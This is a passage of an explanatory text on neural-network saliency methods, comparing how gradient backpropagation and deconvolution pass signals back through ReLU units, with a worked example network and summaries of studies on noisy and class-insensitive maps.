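# How saliency methods pass signals back through rectifiers: indicator masks, rectified signals and discarded negative evidence

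## Rectifiers, the backward pass and a small example network

A saliency method explains one output of a neural network by giving every input feature a score. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and the scores form an image of the same size, called a saliency map or heatmap. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the general task as splitting a single prediction into signed contributions, one per feature. They treat gradient and backpropagation methods as a separate family. These methods need only one or two backward passes through the network, from output to input, so they take less computation than any other kind of attribution. They were also the first kind that researchers applied to deep networks.

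Four well-known saliency methods are gradient backpropagation, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. All four pass signals backward through the same weights, yet their maps can look very different. Much of the difference comes from how each method passes signals back through the rectifier.

### Layers, rectifiers and pooling

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of units that hold one number each. A unit multiplies the values of the units below it by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, its bias. The resulting sum is the unit's pre-activation, z. An activation function then turns z into the unit's activation, a, which is the value that the next layer receives. For unit j, with the index i running over the units below,

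zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ and aⱼ = max(0, zⱼ).

The rectifier, or ReLU (rectified linear unit), is the function max(0, z). It leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit is active if its pre-activation is positive. An inactive unit outputs zero, and a small change in its inputs does not change that output. Each product aᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j.

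Since a rectifier either copies its input or outputs zero, a network built from weighted sums and rectifiers is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches between active and inactive, every output is a linear function of the input. The formula changes only at a kink, an input where some unit's pre-activation crosses zero.

Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, in which each unit looks at a small patch of the layer below and all positions share one set of weights, called a filter. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe such a layer as a convolution with learned filters, followed by a rectifier and, in some layers, max-pooling and contrast normalization. Max-pooling shrinks the layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The network ends by computing a score for each class, and a softmax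 function converts these scores into probabilities. Saliency methods usually start from a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

### Sending a signal backward

The original saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but its score is almost linear close to a given image, and the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel can serve as that pixel's weight. To make the map, they took the absolute value of each derivative, which discards its sign, and in colour images kept the largest value across the three channels. The backward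 signal still has a sign at every unit, and saliency methods differ mainly in how they treat that sign.

Write R for the backward signal, one number per unit. To compute a derivative, the pass starts with R = 1 at the output under study and R = 0 at all other outputs. To go back through a weighted sum, each lower unit i collects the signal of every unit j above it, multiplied by the weight that connects them:

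Rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼRⱼ.

The backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass but sums over the upper units instead of the lower ones. In matrix terms, it multiplies the signal by the transposed weight matrix, which for a convolution means convolving the signal with a flipped copy of the filter. In max-pooling, the signal goes back to the position that held the maximum in the forward pass, and all other positions in the neighbourhood get zero. Zeiler and Fergus call the stored positions of the maxima "switches".

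Simonyan and colleagues compared the gradient with the deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus for each type of layer, and found that the two methods use the same operation for convolutions and max-pooling and differ only at the rectifier. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) started from this difference in *Striving for Simplicity*, where they combined the two methods into guided backpropagation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, describe all three methods with one formula in which only the rectifier's parts vary. Without rectifiers, the network would be linear and the three methods would give the same map.

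Relevance propagation fits this scheme less neatly. It sends back relevance, a share of the output score, so its pass starts with the score itself instead of 1. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) compares it with the gradient and deconvolution on three large image collections and gives its rules for each type of layer. At a weighted sum, relevance propagation divides the relevance of unit j among the lower units according to their contributions aᵢwᵢⱼ, while the other methods use only the weights wᵢⱼ. A lower unit with zero activation therefore receives nothing, however large its weight. Information about the particular image thus enters at every weighted sum, which matters when comparing what the methods do at the rectifier.

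### Evidence for and against an output

A signed map can separate evidence for an output from evidence against it. According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016), a pixel with positive relevance contains evidence for the presence of the class, and a pixel with negative relevance contains evidence against it. Blank areas can also provide evidence. For a handwritten 3, Samek and colleagues point to both the horizontal bar and the missing stroke on the left, since a stroke there would suggest an 8 or a 9.

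The sign of a derivative shows which direction of change in a feature would raise the score, not whether the feature currently adds to it. Suppose that a score contains the term −2u and that the feature u has the value −1. The derivative with respect to u is −2, so raising u would lower the score. But the term currently adds 2 to the score, so the feature counts in favour. Gradient×Input multiplies the derivative by the input, which gives +2, the term's current contribution.

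At a hidden unit, a negative derivative means that more activation in that unit would lower the output. Deleting negative signals in the hidden layers can nevertheless remove evidence for the output, because the signals still have to pass through weights on the way down to the input, and a negative weight would turn a negative signal positive.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with two inputs, i1 and i2, one hidden unit h = max(0, 1 − i1 − i2) and the output y = 1 − h. When i1 = 0.2 and i2 = 0.3, both h and y are 0.5. If i1 rises to 0.3, h falls to 0.4 and y rises to 0.6. The signal at h is −1 because y = 1 − h. The weight from each input to h is also −1, so the signal at each input is the product, +1. Both inputs raise y, even though they affect it only through h, which lowers it. If a method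 deletes the negative signal at h, both inputs get a score of zero. Conversely, a positive signal at a hidden unit becomes negative at any input that reaches the unit through a negative weight.

The same network also shows a weakness of derivatives that is unrelated to deleted signals. Once i1 + i2 exceeds 1, the hidden unit is inactive, y stays at 1, and the derivative with respect to both inputs is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a version with one input, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the derivative at x = 2 is zero. An example meant to isolate the effect of the backward rules should avoid this complication, and leaving out the biases helps.

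### A network with a known answer

When a saliency map of a trained network looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the map is wrong or the network uses unexpected features, because nobody knows for certain which features the network uses. Synthetic training data alone does not remove this uncertainty. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network classified every training image correctly, but their test showed that it used only the objects at the edge. They therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand. One of these networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and finds the dominant colour of an image by counting pixels.

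Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used a trained network and controlled the task instead. They asked questions about computer-rendered scenes, 39,761 of them about a single object each, and checked whether the map fell on that object. This is closer to practice, but it assumes that the network gets its answer from that object. Setting the weights by hand removes the assumption but makes the network less realistic. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim only that a method that fails on a known network is not faithful for networks in general, and they accept that a method that passes may still fail elsewhere.

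For working through backward rules with pencil and paper, a much smaller network is enough. The following one has two inputs, x1 and x2, three hidden units, two outputs and no biases:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h3 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- f = h1 − h2 + 2·h3
- g = h1 + h2

The outputs f and g stand for the scores of two classes. They draw on the same hidden layer and differ only in their output weights. At the input x = (2, 1) the forward pass gives these values:

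| Unit | Pre-activation | Activation | Weight to f | Weight to g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| h3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

So f = 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 and g = 3 + 1 = 4. h3 has the largest output weight in the network, but it adds nothing to f at this input.

The exact dependence on the inputs follows by substitution. Suppose that x1 exceeds x2 and that x1 + x2 is positive, as at (2, 1). Then h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2 and h3 = 0, so that

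f = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2,

g = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1.

Throughout this region, f depends only on x2 and g only on x1. For example, raising x1 from 2 to 3 increases h1 and h2 by 1 each, so f stays at 2 and g rises from 4 to 6. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.5 with x1 at 2 increases f from 2 to 3 and leaves g at 4.

The first of these results comes from a cancellation. Increasing x1 raises h1, which raises f, but it also raises h2, which lowers f by the same amount. Increasing x2 raises h1 and lowers h2, and both changes raise f equally. Half of the influence of x2 on f therefore runs through h2, a unit with a negative weight to f, as in the network of Shrikumar and colleagues.

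Outside the region the formulas change, because other units are active:

| Region | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 0 | 2·x2 | 2·x1 |
| x1 < x2 and x1 + x2 > 0 | 3·x2 − x1 | x1 + x2 |
| x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 < 0 | x2 − x1 | x1 − x2 |
| x1 < x2 and x1 + x2 < 0 | 2·x2 − 2·x1 | 0 |

The kinks lie on the lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 0, where neighbouring formulas give the same value. With x2 fixed at 1, f is constant for all x1 above 1.

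At (2, 1), a map should therefore give x1 a score of zero for f and x2 a score of zero for g. This standard is a local form of an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), which requires zero attribution for any variable on which the function does not depend. The axiom itself covers only variables that never affect the function, whereas f depends on x1 in the other three regions, which a method might fairly take into account. But the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) stays inside the first region after its starting point, so even a method that measures contributions from a zero input should not credit x1 with any part of f. A map that divides up the output score should assign all of f = 2 to x2 and all of g = 4 to x1. The correct maps for the two outputs have no feature in common, so the network is also a simple test of class sensitivity, the degree to which a map changes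 when one explains a different output.

A backward pass that starts with R = 1 at f delivers the signals 1, −1 and 2 to the rectifiers of h1, h2 and h3. Unit h1 is active and receives a positive signal, h2 is active but receives a negative one, and h3 is inactive but receives a positive one. A saliency method could pass back the signals of active units, the positive signals, only the signals that meet both conditions, or all of them.

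## Gradient backpropagation: the indicator mask

Gradient backpropagation passes back the signals of active units and blocks those of inactive units, whatever the sign of the signal. The rule follows from the chain rule, since the rectifier's derivative is 1 where z is positive and 0 where z is negative. If the signal R arrives at a unit's activation, the signal at its pre-activation is therefore

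R · 1[z > 0],

where 1[z > 0] equals 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This factor is the indicator mask. At exactly z = 0 the derivative does not exist. Simonyan and colleagues write the rule with a strict inequality, so a unit with z = 0 counts as inactive.

The forward pass fixes every mask, so the masks depend on the input, through the pre-activations, but not on the backward signal or the output under study. They therefore treat positive and negative signals the same way, and the saliency map is linear in the starting signal. For example, the gradient of f − g is the gradient of f minus the gradient of g, and starting the backward pass with −1 instead of 1 reverses every sign in the map.

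### The gradient as a product of matrices

Let the matrix Wₗ hold the weights of layer l, with one row per unit, and let Dₗ be a diagonal matrix with the masks of that layer on its diagonal. Multiplying the pre-activations by Dₗ gives the activations. For a network with L hidden layers and output weights v,

f(x) = vᵀ D_L W_L ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x + c,

where c collects everything that comes from the biases. The gradient is the transpose of the product in front of x:

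∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ ⋯ W_Lᵀ D_L v.

This expression, read from right to left, describes the backward pass. The signal at the last hidden layer starts as the output weights v. D_L sets the entries of inactive units to zero, W_Lᵀ carries the result down one layer, and the same two steps repeat at each lower layer. Max-pooling can be included as a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the maxima.

The masks stay constant as long as no pre-activation crosses zero. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) uses the term activation pattern for the signs of all pre-activations, and activation region for the set of inputs that share a pattern. Within one region the matrix product is fixed and the gradient is the same vector at every point, so the network is piecewise linear. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) therefore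 treats a network as an affine operator that depends on the input. The transpose of this operator gives exactly the gradient for rectifiers and max-pooling, but not for smooth activations, because their gates change gradually with z.

Multiplying out the matrices turns each derivative into a sum over paths from the input to the output. A path contributes the product of the weights along it if all its units are active, and nothing otherwise.

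### The example network

At (2, 1) the units h1 and h2 are active and h3 is not. The mask turns the signal (1, −1, 2) into (1, −1, 0), and the weights of the first layer carry it to the inputs:

| Input | Through h1 | Through h2 | Through h3 | Derivative of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 · 1 = 1 | 1 · (−1) = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 · 1 = 1 | (−1) · (−1) = 1 | 0 | 2 |

The gradient (0, 2) is correct, since f = 2·x2 in this region. The contributions to x1 cancel only because the mask passes both positive and negative signals. For g, the mask leaves the signal (1, 1, 0) unchanged, and the gradient is (2, 0), which is also correct.

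If x2 stays at 1 and x1 drops from 1.01 to 0.99, the score f rises only from 2 to 2.01. But h2 switches off, h3 switches on, and the masked signal becomes (1, 0, 2), so the gradient jumps from (0, 2) to (−1, 3). At x1 = 1, both pre-activations are zero and the rule gives (1, 1), which is not the gradient on either side.

In general, when unit j switches on, the gradient changes by Rⱼ∇zⱼ, the signal arriving at the unit times the gradient of its pre-activation. Switching on h3 adds 2·(−1, 1), and switching off h2 subtracts −1·(1, −1), which together give the change of (−1, 1). The size of the change doesn't depend on the unit's activation, so a unit just above zero has its full effect on the gradient even though it adds almost nothing to the score.

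In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) show the same jump with the function max(x1, x2). For positive inputs, they build it from the same three hidden units, each with an output weight of 0.5. Its gradient is (1, 0) when x1 is larger and (0, 1) when x2 is larger. They measure the continuity of an explanation by the largest ratio between a change in the map and the change in the input that causes it. In the example above, the entries of the map change by 2 in total while the input moves by 0.02, a ratio of 100. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach the kink. Samek and colleagues argued in 2015 that such jumps also confine a map to local features, but that is a separate question.

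### Saliency maps and the lost sign

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with using derivatives for this purpose earlier, in Bayesian classification. They trained their network on 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they averaged the saliency maps of ten cropped and reflected copies.

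They then tested whether the maps could locate objects. They took the pixels with the highest 5% of scores as examples of the object and those with the lowest 30% as examples of the background, used a colour-based segmentation algorithm to divide up the rest, and drew a box around the largest connected piece. In the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge this gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Unlike the winning system, their network had never been trained on object locations. The result is good evidence that large derivatives tend to fall on the object, although it also depended on the segmentation step.

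Samek and colleagues reduced the three colour derivatives at each pixel to one number, using either the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues had done, or the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squares. If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.5, −0.9 and 0.1, the largest absolute value is 0.9 and the norm is about 1.03. Both methods discard the minus sign, so the reader can't see from either result that more green would lower the class score.

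The sign is lost only after the backward pass, when all cancellations inside the network have already happened. At (2, 1), x1 therefore still gets a score of zero for f. On the other side of the kink, the gradient (−1, 3) appears as (1, 3), so a reader cannot tell that raising x1 would now lower f. The magnitudes remain correct, whereas a method that deletes negative signals in the hidden layers changes them too.

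### Sensitivity and evidence

Even a signed derivative does not indicate whether a feature currently adds to the score, as the term −2u showed. For a car detector, Montavon and colleagues contrast the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" with "what makes this image a car?". The gradient answers the first question. They also point out that the squared derivatives add up to the gradient's squared length, which measures how steeply the score varies, rather than to the score itself. At (2, 1), the squares add up to 4, while f is 2.

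A single region of the example network shows the difference. The inputs (2, 1), (300, 100) and (2, −1) all lie in the region where f = 2·x2, so they have the same gradient, (0, 2), and the same map. But their scores are 2, 200 and −2. Measured from a zero input, x2 counts slightly in favour of f in the first case, strongly in favour in the second and against it in the third. A feature can also account for the whole output and yet have a derivative of zero, as in the one-input network of Sundararajan and colleagues.

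*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the term local attribution for the effect of infinitesimally small changes and global attribution for the effect of a feature relative to a baseline, such as a black image. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that one saliency map cannot in general serve both purposes. The proof uses the fact that a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a constant, while a saliency map has only D numbers. For example, 2·x2 and 2·x2 + 5 have the same gradient, so the gradient cannot account for the difference of 5 between their scores. Without biases, the constant disappears and Gradient×Input recovers the full score.

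A gradient map is therefore a poor guide to evidence, but it gives the exact effect of small changes to the input. How small the changes must be depends on how far the input is from the nearest kink, where a rectifier switches on or off.

### Why gradient maps look noisy

Gradient maps of deep classifiers look grainy, with high scores scattered over single pixels. Nie and colleagues computed them for a picture of a tabby cat with the image classifier VGG-16 and found them very noisy. The maps also changed greatly with the chosen class, so the grain carries information about the output. Nie and colleagues proved that the gradient map is approximately Gaussian noise for a convolutional network with random weights and many filters. The weights of such a network are themselves noise, so this result does not indicate a defect in the method.

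The number of kinks explains much of this in trained networks. The distance from an input to the nearest kink is the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ over all units. In the example network, the kink nearest to (2, 1) comes from h2 and is 1/√2, or about 0.71, away. Kinks are much closer in larger networks. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that the average number of regions along a line segment in a randomly initialized network grows in proportion to the number of units. They also trained fully connected networks to classify handwritten digits and measured the distance from 10,000 sample points to the nearest kink. Throughout training, this distance stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For a network of 192 units, that is roughly 0.002 to 0.008.

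Training moves the kinks, however. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, counted how often units switch along straight lines between points from a breast cancer data set. After training, there were fewer switches between points of the same class and more between points of different classes, so on this small data set the gradient jumps more often where the classification changes.

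An older explanation emphasizes depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks with one input, one output and 200 rectifiers per layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled Brownian motion, so neighbouring inputs had similar values. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

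The proof counts active paths. Suppose each layer has N units and random weights with variance 2/N, and half the units are active for any given input. Going back through one layer multiplies the variance of the signal by N · (2/N) · ½ = 1, so its size stays the same. The signals for two different inputs share only the paths that are active for both. If units switch on independently for each input, a quarter of them are active for both, and each layer multiplies the covariance by N · (2/N) · ¼ = ½. After L layers the correlation is 1/2ᴸ, less than 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline considerably when combined with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values.

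Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to explain why deep networks are hard to train. They analyzed networks only at initialization and expected shattering to decrease during training. Their coin-flip assumption also fails for two nearly identical inputs, which activate nearly the same units. Shattering is still a standard explanation for noisy maps. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) identify irregular input gradients as the root cause of unstable maps and list shattering with depth as one reason the gradients are irregular.

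Measurements on trained networks support a role for the kinks more than for depth. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the grain of a map by its average spatial frequency. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in how sharply the activation function bends at zero. The average frequency was 0.390 in their units with ordinary rectifiers and 0.202 with a smoothed version. Changing the depth had little effect. In a vision transformer, however, rectifiers gave slightly smoother maps (0.239) than the smooth activation GELU (0.248). They also argue that when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, sharp changes in a network's output between inputs produce fine grain within a single map.

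The problem also occurs with weather data. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) added noise to the input of a regional weather model. The forecast changed by only about 1%, but the gradient map changed visibly. They attribute such changes in convolutional networks partly to rectifiers and partly to max-pooling. The noise can switch on inactive rectifiers, opening new paths for the backward signal, and can move the maximum in a pooling window to another position.

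A common remedy, *SmoothGrad* (2017), averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the input. In the example network at (2, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would almost never move a copy across a kink, and the average would stay at (0, 2). At (1, 1), about half of the copies would fall on each side of the line x1 = x2, and the average would be close to (−0.5, 2.5), which is not the gradient of f in any region. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency for their rectifier network from 0.390 to 0.286. They consider this a loss of faithfulness because the smoother map belongs to a smoothed version of the network.

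## Deconvolution: the rectified signal

Deconvolution passes back positive signals and blocks negative ones, whether or not the unit was active in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus designed it to show what the hidden units of a convolutional network respond to, not to explain classifications. This is easy in the first layer, where each filter has the shape of an image patch and can be viewed directly. Units in higher layers receive only the activations of other units, so their activity has to be translated back into pixels.

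### From one activation back to pixels

The translation uses a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which has the layers of the original network in reverse order. Earlier deconvnets learned features from images without labels. This one learns nothing and reuses the weights of the trained network. Zeiler and Fergus run an image through the network, choose one activation in some layer and set all other activations in that layer to zero. They then repeat three steps for each layer on the way down:

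- Unpooling returns each value to the position recorded in the switch.
- Rectification replaces negative values with zero.
- Filtering convolves the result with the transposed filters of the layer.

Suppose a pooling neighbourhood holds the activations 0.2, 0.9, 0 and 0.4. The forward pass sends up 0.9 and records a switch for the second position. If the value 3 comes back to this neighbourhood, unpooling gives 0, 3, 0 and 0. The last filtering step produces the picture, and no rectification follows, so pixels can be negative.

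Deconvolution differs from gradient backpropagation only in the rectification step. Zeiler and Fergus argue that because activations in the network are never negative, a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. They are treating the backward signal as an estimate of the activations in the layer below. In gradient backpropagation, that signal is a derivative, and a negative derivative is meaningful.

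### The rule at the rectifier

If the signal R arrives at a rectifier, deconvolution passes on

max(0, R) = R · 1[R > 0],

whereas the gradient, as Simonyan and colleagues noted, passes on R · 1[z > 0]. Current software uses the same rule for deconvolution. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, describes it as passing back non-negative gradients "without dependence on the sign of the ReLU input". The documentation of Xplique, a similar library for TensorFlow, likewise notes that positive gradients pass even where the input to the rectifier was negative.

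Both libraries start from the derivative of a chosen output instead of an activation. This changes only the scale of the map. Doubling the starting value doubles every later signal, because max(0, 2R) = 2 · max(0, R).

In the example network, the signal that arrives at the three hidden units from f is (1, −1, 2). Rectification turns it into (1, 0, 2), and the weights of the first layer carry it to the inputs:

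| Input | Through h1 | Through h2 | Through h3 | Score for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 · 1 = 1 | 0 | 2 · (−1) = −2 | −1 |
| x2 | 1 · 1 = 1 | 0 | 2 · 1 = 2 | 3 |

The correct map at (2, 1) is (0, 2), but deconvolution gives (−1, 3) because of two errors. It drops the signal at h2, which is active and lowers f, and keeps the signal at h3, which is inactive. The inactive unit has the largest effect on the map because its output weight is large. The map implies that raising x1 would lower f, when it has no effect.

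For g, the signal (1, 1, 0) has no negative entries, so it passes unchanged and gives (2, 0), which is correct at (2, 1).

Neither calculation used the values of x1 and x2, so the map is (−1, 3) for f and (2, 0) for g at every input. Each map is correct in only one region. The map for f is correct where x2 exceeds x1 and x1 + x2 is positive, because the active units there, h1 and h3, are exactly those with positive weights to f. At (1, 2), for example, f = 3·x2 − x1, which matches the map. At the same point g = x1 + x2, so the correct map for g is (1, 1), but deconvolution gives (2, 0).

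Rectification also breaks the linearity of the gradient. Starting with −1 instead of 1 at f sends (−1, 1, −2) to the hidden units, and only the signal at h2 survives. The resulting map is (1, −1). A linear method would reverse the signs of the map for f and give (1, −3).

### Where the image comes in

The same holds for deeper networks. If ρ stands for setting negative entries to zero, the deconvolution map for a network without pooling is

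W₁ᵀ ρ(W₂ᵀ ρ(⋯ W_Lᵀ ρ(v))).

This has the form of the gradient, with ρ in place of the masks D₁ to D_L. Only the masks made the gradient depend on the input, so without them each output has one fixed pattern. If the pass starts from the activation instead of 1, the image affects only the strength of that pattern.

Samek and colleagues demonstrated this in 2015. They trained a network without pooling layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared deconvolution with layer-wise relevance propagation on several images of a 3. When the digit was slightly rotated, the relevance map rotated with it, while the deconvolution map stayed the same. They then used both methods to explain the class "9" for the same images. Relevance propagation marked the gap in the upper left, where a stroke would close the loop of a 9, as evidence against the class, and the gap in the lower left as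 evidence for it. The deconvolution map did not separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

The first result follows from the formula and holds for any network of this kind. The second needs some care, because a deconvolution map can contain negative scores. In the example network, the −1 for x1 comes from h3, a unit that raises f, while the only unit that lowers f does not affect the map. A negative score in a deconvolution map therefore does not reliably indicate evidence against the output.

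Samek and colleagues describe a fixed pattern as the features salient on average for a class. For bicycles, these might be the wheels and the handlebar. If something hides them in a photograph, the network may still recognize the bicycle, perhaps from its rider, but the pattern doesn't explain how.

A fixed pattern can help show what a unit has learned. Springenberg and colleagues trained a network without max-pooling on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used deconvolution without any input image to draw one picture per filter. This worked for the first three layers, but the pictures for higher layers lacked sharp, recognizable structure. Their explanation is that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, whereas a unit in a high layer responds to many different images that no single picture can represent.

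In networks with max-pooling, the switches make the map specific to an image. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) reports that deconvolution pictures contained many edges of the input image with max-pooling, but had no discernible structure with average pooling, which has no maximum to record. The paper mainly studied stochastic pooling, which picks positions at random, and each new choice of positions slightly deformed the picture.

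Switches also partly replace the missing masks. An inactive unit has an activation of zero, so it can be the maximum of its neighbourhood only if no unit there is active. Unpooling therefore sends most of the signal to active units, at least in layers that pooling directly follows. Nie and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a cat, using a network with random weights. The deconvolution map was noise without pooling, but the cat became recognizable after they added a max-pooling layer. They explain this result with a theory of image recovery. Switches don't match the masks exactly, because an active unit that is not the maximum gets no signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may cause the texture-like patterns that often cover deconvolution maps.

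### Two reversals of the same network

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, treat the gradient and deconvolution as two ways to run the same network in reverse. Each layer has a reversed counterpart that takes the signal from above and any information the forward pass stored for it. They call this stored information bottleneck information, because it is usually much less than the full activations. Neither method needs it to reverse a convolution, and both need the switches, which record where the maxima were, to reverse max-pooling. At the rectifier, the gradient needs the mask, which records which units were active, while deconvolution needs no stored information.

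To separate the effects of these choices, they built eight reversed networks, combining four treatments of the rectifier (no change, the mask, rectification, or both) with two treatments of pooling. One pooling treatment used the switches, and the other put every value at the centre of its neighbourhood. Using the mask and rectification together gives guided backpropagation.

On a photograph of a trilobite, only the versions with rectification showed the edges of the image. The gradient gave a fuzzy map. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that sharpness depends mostly on rectification, then on the masks, and least on the switches. One of the eight pictures was clear even without switches, but it used the masks and so still had information about the image. This is compatible with the failure of deconvolution under average pooling, because deconvolution without switches has no information about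 the image.

They explain the edges by analogy with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Replacing the amplitudes with random numbers while keeping the phases leaves the edges of the image visible. Switches similarly record where a filter responded but not how strongly, and rectification keeps the backward signal nonnegative, like the activations. When they fed random positive values into the deconvnet instead of selecting a unit, the result still showed the edges of the photograph.

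This is a problem for the method's original purpose. Zeiler and Fergus found images that strongly activate a unit, then used deconvolution to show what in each image had activated it. One can already learn a lot about the unit from such an image, and the image's switches also affect the deconvolved picture. To find out how much the choice of unit contributes, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the switches and masks of one image and started the pass from the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all units. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly when the pass started in a deep layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the pictures characterize individual units poorly.

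Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that gradient maps also show little class sensitivity, but the evidence for this is less consistent. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for deconvolution, with both trained and random weights. The results may differ because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged a few pictures by eye, and two gradient maps can cover the same object while differing at almost every pixel. Both studies found very little class sensitivity for deconvolution.

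The missing masks also affect which part of the image the map highlights. For units in the last layer, the gradient emphasized the main object in the photograph, while deconvolution responded almost uniformly across the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured this on 4,276 images with hand-marked objects, using the maps as a starting point for a segmentation algorithm. They scored each result by the area it shared with the true object, divided by the total area the two covered. With the image classifier AlexNet, the gradient reached 57.1% and deconvolution 48.3%. A fixed blob, the same for every image, reached 46.3% and classified more pixels correctly than deconvolution (79.0% against 75.9%).

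Mahendran and Vedaldi also trained networks to reconstruct an image from a classifier's output plus some of the stored information. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the masks alone, and adding the masks to the switches lowered it by another 15%. Deconvolution therefore keeps the switches, which are more useful for reconstructing the image, but not the masks, which pick out the object.

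### What the pictures are good for

Zeiler and Fergus's use of deconvolution is the best argument for it. For each feature map (the units that share a filter), they found the nine strongest activations in the ImageNet validation images and showed the nine deconvolution pictures next to the original image patches. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as meshes, the fourth to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. In one case the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the deconvolution pictures showed that the feature responded to the grass in the background.

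The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve a network. In the design by Krizhevsky and colleagues that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, the second-layer pictures showed aliasing, false patterns that arise when a filter samples the image too coarsely. Another part of the diagnosis came from the first-layer filters, which are visible without deconvolution. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the step between first-layer filter positions from 4 pixels to 2 and the filter size from 11×11 to 7×7. After these changes, the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 16.5% of validation images, down from 18.2%.

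Zeiler and Fergus checked their pictures by moving a grey square across an image and recording the activity of the strongest feature map in the fifth layer. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the picture. This supports the claim that the pictures show the part of the image the feature responds to, though the check covers only three images and does not compare the rectification rule with an alternative. The check also shows why a picture of a feature does not explain the network's choice of class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature responded to text on the car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel.

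Later researchers nevertheless used deconvolution to explain classifications, where its weaknesses matter more. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), lists its relatively high resolution as a strength and its inability to distinguish between classes as a weakness. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether deconvolution can reveal that a network relies on a watermark. They trained some networks to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, and others on photographs in which half of each had one. The first group's performance fell when the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that these networks had used it.

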